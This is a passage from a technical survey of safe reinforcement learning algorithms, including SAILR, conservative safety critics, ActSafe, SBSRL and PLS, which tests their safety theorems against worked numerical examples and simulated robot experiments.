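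The main term of its regret is of order (H³/(τ − c⁰)) × √(S³AK). The slack, τ − c⁰, divides a term that grows with K, so reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the main term ten times as large at every K. In StepMix, slack affects only the added term. The difference arises because the best policy under a cost budget often uses the whole budget, so any pessimistic estimate of its cost exceeds the limit. If the estimate is 0.02 too high, the agent can run this policy only in a mixture with the safe one. The safe policy's share would be 0.02/0.12, or 17%, with a slack of 0.1, and 0.02/0.03, or 67%, with a slack of 0.01. The agent still has to mix in the safe policy as the error shrinks. Under a reward floor, the optimal policy is above the floor by κ + Δ₀, so the agent can eventually run it without mixing.

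OptPess-LP can also be too cautious to learn anything. When Li and colleagues compared four algorithms in an environment with 4 states, 2 actions and 3 steps, it followed the safe policy throughout. Its penalty after n visits is (1 + HS) × √(Z/n), where Z is a logarithmic term. In that environment, with K = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is still about 0.6 per step after 10,000 visits, or 1.8 over an episode whose cost cannot exceed 3.

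The second agent has no safe policy to start from, so it may exceed the budget early on. Liu and colleagues prove that its total violation stays below a constant that doesn't depend on K. Their algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, tightens the budget by a margin that shrinks over time. It also penalizes cost, with a weight that rises after episodes whose estimated cost exceeds the tightened budget and falls after episodes whose estimated cost is below it.

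A bounded total violation can still be large, because the bound allows the largest possible violation in every episode until the margin has shrunk to half the slack. For 5 states, 5 actions, 3 steps, a slack of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the margin formula implies that this takes about 19 billion episodes. The definition of total violation is also lenient. It adds up the differences between cost and budget before discarding negative totals, so safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones. An agent that alternated forever between one unit over budget and one unit under would have a bounded total violation, even though half of its episodes were unsafe.

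### Using a better fallback policy

If exploration is slow because the safe policy has little slack, the agent can first look for a policy with more. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) does this for problems with cost budgets in which the objective may change arbitrarily between episodes. Let d be the slack of the given policy and ρ the largest slack of any policy. The paper's algorithm, MA-OPS, searches for a high-slack policy while using the given one for safety. After on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes, it has found a policy with a slack of at least ρ/2, which becomes the new fallback.

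The resulting regret is of order √K/ρ + 1/(dρ), ignoring factors that depend on the size of the environment. With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, this is 2√K + 200. The earlier DOPE+ algorithm, designed for a fixed objective, has a regret bound of order √K/d + 1/d², or 100√K + 10,000. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no safe algorithm can improve on the new rate by more than logarithmic factors. With a reward floor, the policy with the most slack is the optimal one, so ρ = κ + Δ₀ and the 1/(dρ) term has the same form as the lower bound of Yang and colleagues.

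Like EpsMix, MA-OPS and the algorithm in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) choose at random between two policies at the start of an episode. Their guarantees of zero violation therefore also average over that choice.

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for large state spaces in environments that are linear in known features. The paper illustrates the algorithm's main idea with a one-step problem, in which the agent runs the safe policy only while its uncertainty about that policy's safety exceeds half the slack. The number of such rounds grows with the logarithm of K and with the inverse square of the slack, so reducing the slack to a tenth again requires about a hundred times as many rounds.

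### What a floor on expected return leaves unprotected

Li and colleagues motivate the episode-wise constraint with a robot that should suffer no damage while it learns to walk. Their theorem does not guarantee this, because it constrains only the average return. Suppose the floor is 2.2, the highest possible return is 3, and a robot that falls over earns nothing. The robot can then fall in almost 27% of episodes and still meet the floor, if it earns the maximum in the rest.

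Like SPIBB's theorem, the floor covers only the return from the starting state, so a policy may lose everything in a rare state. This problem can get worse as the agent improves. Once the agent can guarantee a return of 2.6, it can give up 0.4 and still meet the floor. That is enough to lose everything from a state worth 2 that it visits in a fifth of episodes. Optimism makes such losses more likely in rarely visited states, where the agent has tried few actions and the upper bounds are high.

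The baseline cannot help in these states, because StepMix fixes the hand-over step before the episode starts and never returns control to the baseline. Other methods switch within an episode in response to events. The setting also assumes that every episode begins from the same state, so a robot that breaks in one episode is intact in the next.

For some hazards, a constraint on the whole episode is still the natural choice. In an example from Kitamura and colleagues, a drone can tolerate a brief period of high power use but not an empty battery. When a single action can do the damage, the relevant measure is the number of episodes that contain at least one unsafe action, as in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026).

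## Intervening when an action is worse than the fallback

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents an algorithm called SAILR. Unlike StepMix, SAILR can hand control to the fallback policy mid-episode. It checks each action the agent proposes, and if the action's expected cost exceeds the fallback policy's by more than a threshold η, the fallback policy acts instead.

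### Adding up advantages

Let V^μ(s) be the expected discounted cost of the fallback policy μ from state s. SAILR uses the same kind of advantage as Soft-SPIBB, but measures it in cost instead of reward:

A(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s).

A positive advantage is therefore bad.

To find the cost of another policy π, follow it along a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … and add up

γ^t × [ c(s_t, a_t) + γV^μ(s_{t+1}) − V^μ(s_t) ]

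over all steps t. The values cancel in pairs: step 0 contributes γV^μ(s₁), step 1 contributes −γV^μ(s₁), and so on. What remains is the trajectory's total discounted cost minus V^μ(s₀). The average of c(s_t, a_t) + γV^μ(s_{t+1}) is Q^μ(s_t, a_t), so each bracket averages to an advantage. Therefore

V^π(s₀) = V^μ(s₀) + E_π[ A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + … ].

This is the identity behind Adv-Soft-SPIBB, written for costs. It also accounts for the cost of gambling in the two-state example, where the fallback policy is to stay put. The risky action has an advantage of 0.495 in S, and every advantage in B is zero because all actions there cost the same. An agent that always takes the risky action spends an average of 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995) = 66.9 discounted steps in S, and 66.9 × 0.495 gives the same cost of 33.1 as before.

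### How a small tolerance accumulates

If no action has an advantage above η, the discounted sum of advantages is at most η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the total can be 100 times the per-step tolerance η.

| Threshold η | Risky action allowed? | Bound on expected cost | Actual expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | yes | 50 | 33.1 |

The bound of 1 is nearly exact for smaller risks. If the risky action led to B with probability 0.000101, its advantage would be 0.01, so the rule would allow it at every step and the expected cost would reach 0.99. Keeping the expected cost within d of the fallback policy's cost requires a threshold of (1 − γ)d.

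Wagener and colleagues instead assign a cost of 1 when the agent enters an unsafe state, which it can never leave, and no cost afterwards. If every episode has a 1 − γ chance of ending after each step, the expected cost is the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state before the episode ends.

In these units, every cost in the two-state example is a hundredth of what it was before. The risky action has an advantage of 0.00495, so thresholds of 0.01 and 0.5 both allow it, and the accident probability is 0.331. The bounds are still 1 and 50, which are useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

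The paper's proof contains a sharper bound. After an accident, the agent accumulates no further advantages, and the discounted share of time it spends in unsafe states equals the accident probability. If the fallback policy never fails and the agent knows the advantages exactly, the accident probability is at most η/(1 − γ + η). This bound is 0.5 for η = 0.01 and 0.98 for η = 0.5. For η = 0.00495 it is 0.331, which equals the true accident probability, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

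Several other methods intervene when the estimated cost itself is high. This can increase the risk of an accident in states where the fallback policy is also dangerous. Suppose that from some state the fallback policy has a 60% chance of an accident, and that another action would reduce it to 50%. A 10% limit on cost would block the better action and hand control to the fallback policy. SAILR allows the action because its advantage is −0.1.

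### Conditions on the intervention rule

In practice, SAILR works with an estimate Q̂ of the fallback policy's cost. Wagener and colleagues call the rule σ-admissible if Q̂ lies between 0 and γ and, in every safe state and for every action,

Q̂(s, a) + σ ≥ c(s, a) + γ E[ Q̂(s′, μ) ],

where Q̂(s′, μ) is the estimated cost of following the fallback policy from the next state. Apart from an error of at most σ, the estimate has to cover the immediate cost plus its own prediction for the next step.

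Whatever policy the learner proposes, the combination of that policy and the interventions then has an expected cost of at most

Q̂(s, μ) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ).

The proof uses the same cancelling sum with Q̂(s, μ) in place of V^μ, since the sum works with any function. Admissibility limits each bracket to at most σ plus the estimated advantage. The rule keeps the average estimated advantage at or below η because the fallback policy's actions have an average advantage of zero.

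Wagener and colleagues state this bound for the starting distribution, but the argument works from any state. The guarantee therefore holds uniformly over states and time steps, relative to the fallback policy's estimated cost from the same point. Because it holds for every policy the learner could propose, it also covers every round of training without a union bound over policies.

The theorem assumes admissibility, so it contains no failure probability. If Q̂ is estimated from data, δ enters through the confidence event on which Q̂ is admissible. Wagener and colleagues suggest pessimistic offline methods as one way to construct suitable estimates. Applying the backward recursion of pessimistic value iteration to the fallback policy's costs gives an estimate that is admissible with σ = 0 on its confidence event.

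An upper bound on cost is not enough by itself. Return to the original costs, with 100 for being in B, and suppose that Q̂ is 0.6 in S both for staying put and for the risky action. Both figures are valid upper bounds on the true costs of 0 and 0.495. But the estimated advantage is zero, so even a threshold of η = 0 allows the risky action forever. Pessimism about the fallback policy has hidden the difference between the two actions. Admissibility detects the problem, because the right-hand side for the risky action is

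0.99 × (0.005 × 100 + 0.995 × 0.6) = 1.086.

The rule is therefore admissible only with σ of at least 0.486, and the guaranteed cost rises to about 49.

The estimate must also be very accurate. If Q̂ differs from an admissible estimate by up to e, σ can grow by (1 + γ)e. With γ = 0.99, e must be at most 0.00025 in every safe state and for every action to keep the resulting increase in accident probability below 0.05.

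### Removing the safeguard after training

SAILR also aims to produce a policy that is safe without interventions. When the fallback policy takes over during training, SAILR ends the learner's record of the episode with a reward of −1. This penalty replaces the safety constraint, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train on these records.

If the learned policy's return in this modified problem is within ε of the optimum, its accident probability without interventions is at most the training bound plus ε. Removing the safeguard changes the outcome only if the policy chooses an action that the rule would have blocked. In the modified problem, each such choice incurs a penalty of 1 and forfeits later reward, so a policy within ε of the optimum makes one with a discounted probability of at most ε.

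This argument requires every state to have at least one permitted action. SAILR's rule ensures this because the action with the lowest estimated cost never has a positive advantage. Other rules may block every action in some states. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for moving to such a state and 0 for staying away. With a penalty of 1 and γ = 0.99, moving has a return of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the best policy moves. If the blocked actions are fatal, this policy will always have an accident once the safeguard is removed.

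The condition on ε is hard to meet. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns can reach 100, but keeping the extra accident probability below 0.01 requires a return within 0.01 of the optimum. A penalty of R instead of 1 reduces the extra probability to ε/R but weakens the guarantee on reward. Wagener and colleagues trained with PPO in their experiments, and the paper gives no bound on ε for PPO. The guarantee during training does not depend on ε.

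### When the best policy would trigger interventions

The learned policy's return falls short of the optimal safe policy's by at most

P × (2 − γ)/(1 − γ) + ε,

where P is the discounted probability that the optimal policy would trigger an intervention. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 101. If P is 0.1, the permitted loss is about 10 out of a possible 100.

One objection is that this guarantee is useful only if interventions become rare, and the paper gives no general condition under which they do. Interventions on the learned policy do become rare as ε shrinks. But P depends on the optimal policy and the intervention rule, so further training under the same rule leaves it unchanged. Wagener and colleagues identify two cases in which P is zero. In one, the problem has no real safety constraint and the user turns the rule off. In the other, the optimal policy never has accidents and the rule uses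 the exact costs of the safest possible policy. They acknowledge that P can otherwise be positive. SAILR can refine its rule with new data, which may reduce P, but no theorem shows how fast.

In the two-state example with the original costs, a budget of 1 would allow two risky steps, which have a combined expected cost of 0.98. However, the threshold that guarantees the agent stays within this budget, η = 0.01, blocks both steps. If each risky step earned a reward of 1 and staying put earned nothing, the learned policy would earn nothing. Unlike a test on total accumulated cost, the advantage test does not account for how much of the budget remains.

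### SAILR on simulated robots

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated tasks. In one, a point-like robot earns reward for moving quickly around a circle of radius 5, but must stay within 2.5 units of the centre line. The fallback policy brakes until the robot stops. In the other, a two-legged robot called the half-cheetah earns reward for speed, and one of its parts must stay at a height between 0.4 and 1. They ran the first task with 10 random seeds and the second with 8.

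On the point robot, SAILR had fewer violations during training, safer final policies and higher returns than three constrained learning methods. On the half-cheetah, it had orders of magnitude fewer violations, and its final performance was comparable to that of constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard method that constrains each policy update.

These results are much better than the theorem guarantees. With a neural-network estimate for the point robot, the threshold was η = 0.08. Even with perfect estimates and a fallback policy that never fails, the sharper bound would allow an accident probability of 0.08/0.09, or 89%. For the half-cheetah's planning-based rule, η was 0.2 and the corresponding bound is 95%. The constrained methods had a target of 1%. Only the point-robot runs that used a dynamics model had η = 0, which leaves estimation error as the only source of extra risk.

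An additional safety margin is part of the explanation. Wagener and colleagues computed advantages with a cost that starts to rise before the robot reaches the boundary, at a distance of 0.5 for the point robot, instead of the accident cost. Without this margin, only the version with a correct model was both safe in training and successful afterwards. A model with half the robot's true mass led to a growing number of violations and unstable learning. The real robot needs about 2 units to stop from top speed, but this model predicts about 1. Restoring the margin greatly reduced the violations.

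The half-cheetah experiments also support the requirement that every state have a permitted action. One rule predicted the height one step ahead and intervened if it was outside a range slightly narrower than the safe one. This rule prevented every violation in training, but the final policies were consistently unsafe. Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably left some states with no permitted action. A rule that planned 16 steps ahead produced safe final policies, though each run took 24 hours on a 64-core server.

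SAILR also needs a lot of data before learning starts. The neural network for the point robot was trained on 10 million examples, collected by placing the robot in states across the environment, taking an action and then braking. A simulator can generate this data safely, but a real robot would have accidents while collecting it.

### Training a critic to overestimate danger

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses neither a fallback policy nor a model. Its agent, CSC, receives only a signal showing whether a failure has occurred. A neural network called the safety critic estimates Q_C(s, a), the probability of a failure if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy.

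The training objective pushes this estimate upwards. The network minimizes

½ × (squared prediction error) + α × (average Q_C of recorded actions − average Q_C of the current policy's actions).

The second term raises the failure estimates for actions the current policy would choose, relative to those for recorded actions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapted it from conservative Q-learning, which uses the opposite sign to underestimate rewards.

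Let χ be the permitted failure probability and F the failure rate in the previous round of training. The agent draws an action from its policy and takes it if

Q_C(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)(χ − F).

If the action fails the test, the agent draws another. If 100 draws all fail, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. This differs from using a fallback policy because nobody has shown that that action is safe.

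The test is extremely strict. With γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, the limit is 0.0003 even if the previous round had no failures. If F is above χ, the limit is negative and no probability can pass, so the agent relies entirely on the last resort when its policy is most dangerous.

### Which steps of the argument are proved

The analysis uses the advantage decomposition with the previous policy in place of a fallback policy. Each update may change the policy only slightly, as measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If k is the limit on this change, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's failure probability is at most

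χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2k) γM/(1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates advantages, and M is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average advantage. The last term accounts for the new policy visiting different states from the old one.

The step from a small policy change to a limited change in expected cost is a proved result from earlier work. The other steps need more support:

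- The proof assumes that every action passes the critic's test, but the algorithm sometimes takes actions that fail it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the guarantee early in training, while the critic is inaccurate.
- The measured failure rate has to be close to the true one. By Hoeffding's inequality, limiting ζ to 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 episodes under the same policy. The theorem has ζ shrinking in proportion to 1/N for N samples, but the usual rate is 1/√N, which the paper itself uses in a later proof.
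- The critic has to overestimate advantages by enough. The theory behind conservative Q-learning supports this on average if α is large enough, but the required α depends on unknown constants, and the argument does not account for the error of a neural network.

The definitions also mix discounted and undiscounted costs. The failure probability covers the whole episode without discounting, while the decomposition in the proof discounts later steps. An excess risk of 0.0003 per step adds up to 0.03 with discounting, but to 0.15 without it over the experiments' 500-step episodes.

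Even if all the assumptions hold, the bound is vacuous at the settings that Bharadhwaj and colleagues used. With k = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and their general limit of M = 2, the last term is about 2,800. To cancel it, the critic would have to overestimate advantages by 28 on average. An advantage is a difference between two probabilities, so the error cannot exceed 2. Even if M were only 0.001, the last term would be 1.4, which is greater than any probability.

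A further theorem states that the total number of failures over T steps grows only like √T if χ shrinks over time. It relies on the same assumptions, and its bound also grows with the number of states, which is infinite for a robot with continuous positions.

### Failures during training

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC with four random seeds on five simulated tasks. A point-like agent and a car had to avoid traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without leaving a marked area in another, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. They compared CSC with CPO, two versions of ordinary reinforcement learning (one with a penalty for failures), and a method that estimates uncertainty with 20 critics.

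CSC reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task performance. The permitted failure rate in the main comparison was 3%. In tests with several limits, the failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Stricter limits led to fewer failures but slower learning. Failures still occurred with χ = 0, which is unavoidable when the agent starts with no knowledge of what causes them. Adding 1,000 labelled examples of safe and unsafe situations before training reduced failures in the car task.

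The experiments support the method as a whole more strongly than they support pessimism's role in it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues report nearly the same performance with α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5, although α controls how strongly the critic overestimates danger.

SAILR outperformed constrained methods that included a version of CSC. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the intervention rule, because CSC had to discover the dangers by failing, while SAILR also had a braking or planning policy to fall back on and, in most versions, a model of the robot.

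## Approving whole policies before each episode

SAILR checks one action at a time, so its theorem has to bound the sum of small excesses over an episode. An agent with a model of its environment can instead check a complete policy before the episode starts. It simulates the policy in every plausible model and runs it only if the expected total cost stays within the budget in all of them.

In the two-state example, suppose the data are consistent with any probability of reaching B between 0.002 and 0.01, and the budget is 1. In the worst of these models, always taking the risky action has a cost of 49.7, so the agent rejects that policy. It accepts taking the risky action once and then staying put, which has a cost of 0.99, but rejects taking it twice, which has a cost of 1.96. If more data lower the upper limit to 0.005, the agent may take the risky action twice, whereas SAILR's threshold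 for the same budget blocked taking it even once.

### Exploring first, then seeking reward

The two-state example has only one unknown number, but for a robot the unknown is a function that maps every state and action to a next state. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) models this function with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives a best guess and an error bar at every point. On the confidence event, the real dynamics lie within the error bars in every episode. The pessimistic cost of a policy is its highest expected cost under any model that fits within all the error bars so far.

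ActSafe starts from a set of policies already known to be safe. It approves a new policy π if some approved policy π′ satisfies

pessimistic cost of π′ + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where d is the budget and D(π, π′) limits how much the expected cost can rise when the agent switches from π′ to π. The true cost of π′ is at most its pessimistic cost, so the true cost of π is at most d. By induction, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that ActSafe runs in any episode meets the expected-cost constraint.

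An agent that only sought reward among approved policies could get stuck, because it might never collect the data needed to approve a better one. ActSafe therefore ignores reward for a fixed number of episodes and runs the approved policy that passes through the most uncertain situations, then switches to maximizing reward. The number of exploration episodes in the theorem grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64.

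As and colleagues could not compute D or the exact worst case in their experiments, so they used two methods that the theorem does not cover. With Gaussian processes, they simulated each plan several times, drawing each next state at random from the model's prediction, and used the highest resulting cost. For tasks with camera images, they trained several neural networks and added a penalty proportional to the networks' disagreement, with a weight they set by hand.

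On two small control tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no safety costs in ten exploration episodes. A version that relied only on the best guess incurred costs, although it later earned more reward. In the image tasks, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than three other methods, but the first 200,000 of 5 million steps were a warm-up in which safety did not count.

### Checking a finite sample of models

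Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the worst case with a finite sample. Their algorithm, SBSRL, works as follows:

1. Before learning starts, it draws M random functions from the Gaussian process. Each is a complete model of the environment.
2. Before each episode, it trims these functions so that they stay within the current error bars.
3. It approves the policies whose expected cost is at most d minus a safety margin in all M models.
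4. Among the approved policies that would collect enough information, it runs the one with the highest reward under the best guess. It then updates the error bars.

A policy collects enough information if the error bars along its predicted path add up to at least a chosen threshold. This condition replaces ActSafe's separate exploration phase. If the policy with the highest reward already meets it, exploration does not reduce the reward. When no approved policy meets it, learning ends and SBSRL returns the approved policy with the highest predicted reward.

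The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy approved in any episode has a true expected cost of at most d. The proof needs just one of the M models to be close to the real environment, with an error of at most ζ in each state variable everywhere. The agent doesn't know which model this is, but an approved policy has passed the test in all of them. The margin covers the remaining difference:

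margin = ζ × √q × T² × C_max / σ.

Here q is the number of state variables, T the episode length, C_max the highest cost per step and σ the standard deviation of the environment's random noise. If ζ is much smaller than σ, the noise almost hides the model's error, so the real and simulated next states have nearly the same distribution. At each of the T steps, the remaining mismatch can change the episode's total cost by at most about T × C_max.

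One δ covers the chance that none of the M models is close, and the other covers the chance that the error bars are wrong. If the bars are right, trimming can only move a model closer to the truth. Vignola and colleagues point out that safety requires only the initial trimming, which relies on an assumed limit rather than data. An agent that skipped the later trimming would therefore be safe with probability 1 − δ, but would lose the guarantee of finding a good policy.

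### More than a billion models

The number of models has to satisfy

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p), with p = exp( −q × (B²/2 + φ) ).

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues derived the original version of this bound in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025). The value p is a lower limit on the chance that one random model is close enough to the real dynamics. The small-ball exponent φ measures how rarely a random function stays within ζ of the initial best guess everywhere. An exponent of 3 means a probability of e⁻³, or about 5%. B limits the size and complexity of the difference between the real dynamics and the best guess. This difference reduces the probability by a factor of at most exp(B²/2). All q state variables have to be close at once, so their probabilities multiply.

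With q = 4, B = 2 and φ = 3, a random model has a probability of at least e⁻²⁰, or about one in 485 million, of being close enough. For δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 1.45 billion models. The table shows how this number changes with B and the number of state variables.

| State variables | B | Required models (φ = 3, δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3.6 million |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 billion |
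| 4 | 3 | 32 trillion |
| 8 | 2 | 7 × 10¹⁷ |

Confidence is cheap by comparison. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises 1.45 billion to only 3.35 billion.

An exponent of 3 is also optimistic, because the safety margin must be smaller than the slack of the initial safe policy. Suppose episodes last 100 steps, each step costs at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the slack is 10. With four state variables, the margin is 200,000 × ζ, so ζ must be below 0.00005. If the Gaussian process starts with a standard deviation of 1, a function drawn from it is within 0.00005 of the best guess at a single point with a probability of about 0.00004. Being that close everywhere is even less likely, so φ is above 10 and the theorem requires more than 10²¹ models. With an initial standard deviation of 0.01, it would still require at least 35 trillion models.

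A larger ζ reduces the number of models but uses up more of the slack. For Matérn processes, a common family, Prajapat and colleagues give an upper bound on φ that grows like (1/ζ)^(n/ν), where n is the number of state and action variables and ν measures smoothness. With n = 5 and ν = 2.5, halving ζ quadruples the bound.

Vignola and colleagues used 30 models in their Gaussian-process experiments. In the example that requires 1.45 billion models, the theorem guarantees only a 1 in 16 million chance that at least one of 30 models is close enough.

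They describe the bound as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer models are enough in practice. This is plausible because a policy's cost depends on the dynamics only along the paths it takes. The test also works whenever one sampled model assigns the policy at least its true cost, even if that model is wrong elsewhere. But no theorem guarantees that 30 models are enough.

A weaker guarantee would be available if the real environment were a random draw from the Gaussian process. If a policy is chosen before 30 models are drawn at random and is safe in all of them, then with 95% confidence it is unsafe in at most 9.5% of all such models. But SBSRL searches for a policy that is safe in those same 30 models, so even this figure does not apply directly.

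### A policy that is safe in every initial model

SBSRL also needs a policy that meets the budget with some slack in every initial model. This assumption ensures that the agent always has a policy to approve, but the safety of approved policies does not depend on it. The sampled models always stay within the initial range, so a policy that is safe throughout that range passes in every episode and remains available as a fallback.

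The assumption is strong, because the initial range contains every function within B standard deviations of the best guess, however erratic. If the model initially predicts a car's next position with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and B = 2, the policy must be safe even if the car lands 20 centimetres off in the worst direction at every step. At 60 steps per second, these errors could add up to 12 metres in one second. ActSafe makes a weaker assumption, requiring its initial policies to be safe only in the real environment.

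The user can build the initial model from a simulator or from recorded data, but must also know a valid limit B on its error. If B is too small, the real dynamics may lie outside the range that the agent checks.

### Tests in simulation and on a race car

Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL with Gaussian processes on the pendulum and cart tasks, using five random seeds for each. SBSRL met the constraint in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked the constraint only in the best-guess model violated it in both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL found a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

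Besides the number of models, these runs differed from the theorem in three ways. The planner penalized violations in the sampled models instead of ruling them out, and the researchers chose the safety margin by experiment. They also drew fresh randomness at every simulated step instead of keeping each sampled function fixed for the whole episode.

In a separate comparison, the sampling method from the theorem, again with 30 models, had no violations. Another variant, which drew new functions from the updated Gaussian process before each episode, had small violations in the cart task. The reported averages and standard deviations match what a single violating run out of five would produce. With enough models, this variant would also have a safety guarantee.

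For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks, a version they say the theorems do not cover. After training it on recorded data, they ran it 25 times on each of five simulated tasks, including control of a humanoid and a four-legged robot. It met the constraint throughout and earned more reward than the other safe methods, including SOOPER. In the cart task, using more than five networks widened the gap to the constraint limit and slightly reduced performance.

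They also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a target behind a stack of tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the budget allowed light contact. They first trained the networks on 25,000 recorded steps of a safe but mediocre policy. In 75 further episodes with each of three seeds, SBSRL improved on that policy's reward and stayed within the budget. A version that averaged the networks' cost estimates, instead of requiring the policy to meet the budget under each network's estimate, had higher costs.

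### Adjusting two numbers at deployment

Safe policies are much easier to find if the agent fixes most of the policy in advance. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called PLS, which trains a neural network on recorded episodes to imitate the actions that led to a given total reward and total cost. At deployment, the user enters a target reward and a target cost, so one network contains a family of policies indexed by these two numbers.

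The policy's actual cost can be well above or below the target. PLS therefore uses a Gaussian process to learn how the actual cost depends on the two targets. It starts with a pair of targets known to be safe and approves a new pair z′ if, for some approved pair z,

upper bound on the cost of z + L × distance(z, z′) ≤ b,

where b is the budget and L limits how fast the cost can change with the targets. This has the same form as ActSafe's rule, but the agent searches two dimensions instead of the space of all policies. PLS first tests uncertain pairs to enlarge the approved set, then looks for the highest reward within it.

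With probability at least 1 − δ, every pair that PLS tries keeps expected cost within the budget. The upper bounds must hold for all candidate pairs and all tests at once, so PLS sets them more standard deviations above the estimate as testing continues. With 400 candidates and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.4 standard deviations in the first test and 6.1 in the hundredth.

The safety guarantee depends mainly on the assumptions that the starting pair is safe and that a Gaussian process is a suitable model. Wachi and colleagues suggest choosing low targets to obtain a safe starting pair, but some policies they measured had actual costs above the target. They justify the Gaussian process with a theorem about large data sets and nearly deterministic environments, though a small bias remains even under those conditions. They acknowledge that inaccurate models may lead to a few unsafe deployments.

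In a comparison with six methods that learn only from recorded data, PLS was the only method whose average cost stayed within the limit in all nine simulated locomotion tasks. The same type of network with its target cost set to the limit exceeded the limit in two tasks, with costs of 2.23 and 1.12 times the limit. PLS reduced these to 0.77 and 0.90 times the limit, while the normalized reward fell from 0.47 to 0.41 in one task and from 0.60 to 0.59 in the other.

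PLS can find nearly the best targets, but the best policy may lie outside the family that the network learned.

### When an approved episode goes wrong

Once an episode begins, none of these three algorithms can replace the policy. Suppose the budget is 10 and a robot has a 10% chance of getting stuck against an obstacle at the start of a 100-step episode, with a cost of 1 for each step it is stuck. The expected cost is 10, so the agent can approve the policy, but one episode in ten has a cost of 100. Vignola and colleagues state that their constraint does not limit the cost of each trajectory.

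An agent that monitors the cost during the episode could do better. Under Wendl and colleagues' switching rule, a fallback policy that can free the robot at a cost of at most 1 would take over after about nine steps and keep the total near 10. The agent also observes the cost so far rather than predicting it, so it can detect trouble even if the model is wrong.

Like the earlier tests of average return, SBSRL's test can also miss a disaster from a rare starting state.

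Switching during the episode has weaknesses too. SOOPER's rule allows the repeated gamble in the two-state example, but a test of the whole policy rejects it. As and colleagues add that filters that correct individual actions can make exploration arbitrarily bad.

The two approaches are compatible in principle. If the state includes the cost so far, a policy can contain its own rule for switching to the fallback, and the simulations before the episode will include the switch. The theorem of Vignola and colleagues would cover such a policy if the enlarged state met its assumptions about noise and smoothness. Those assumptions would need adapting, because the theorem requires random noise in every state variable and the agent computes the cost so far exactly.

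## Guaranteeing safety at every time step

A constraint that applies at every step of the actual trajectory raises a new difficulty, because a state can be safe now but have no safe continuation. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, give the example of a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall. The car has not hit anything yet, but even a Formula 1 driver could not avoid the crash. An agent that checks only the next step can reach such a state without failing a check.

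### Testing each action, with an emergency stop

MASE, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, deals with these states by assuming that the agent can always stop. Its constraint is

g(s_h, a_h) ≤ b_h at every step h,

where g is an unknown cost between 0 and 1, and b_h is a limit that the agent learns only when it reaches step h.

The changing limit makes the formulation general. A constant b_h restricts the cost of each step. To restrict the total cost of an episode instead, the user sets b_h to whatever remains of the budget:

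b_{h+1} = ( b_h − g(s_h, a_h) ) / γ.

The division by γ accounts for later costs counting less. The paper also converts a limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states, but this conversion is harder to use because b_h then depends on visit probabilities that an agent cannot calculate without knowing the dynamics.

The agent estimates the cost as μ(s, a) with a margin Γ(s, a). When the confidence event holds, the true cost is within Γ of μ for all state-action pairs. The agent takes an action only if its pessimistic cost, μ + Γ, is at most b_h. If the agent reaches a state where no action meets this condition, it uses an emergency stop, which returns it to the starting state with certainty.

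When the confidence bounds hold, every action that passes the test stays within the safety limit, and the emergency stop is safe by assumption. The constraint therefore holds at every step of every episode with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the margins remain valid as the agent updates them. The paper proves this for costs that follow a generalized linear model or can be modeled with a Gaussian process. The agent does not need a model of the dynamics because it never has to predict which state an action leads to.

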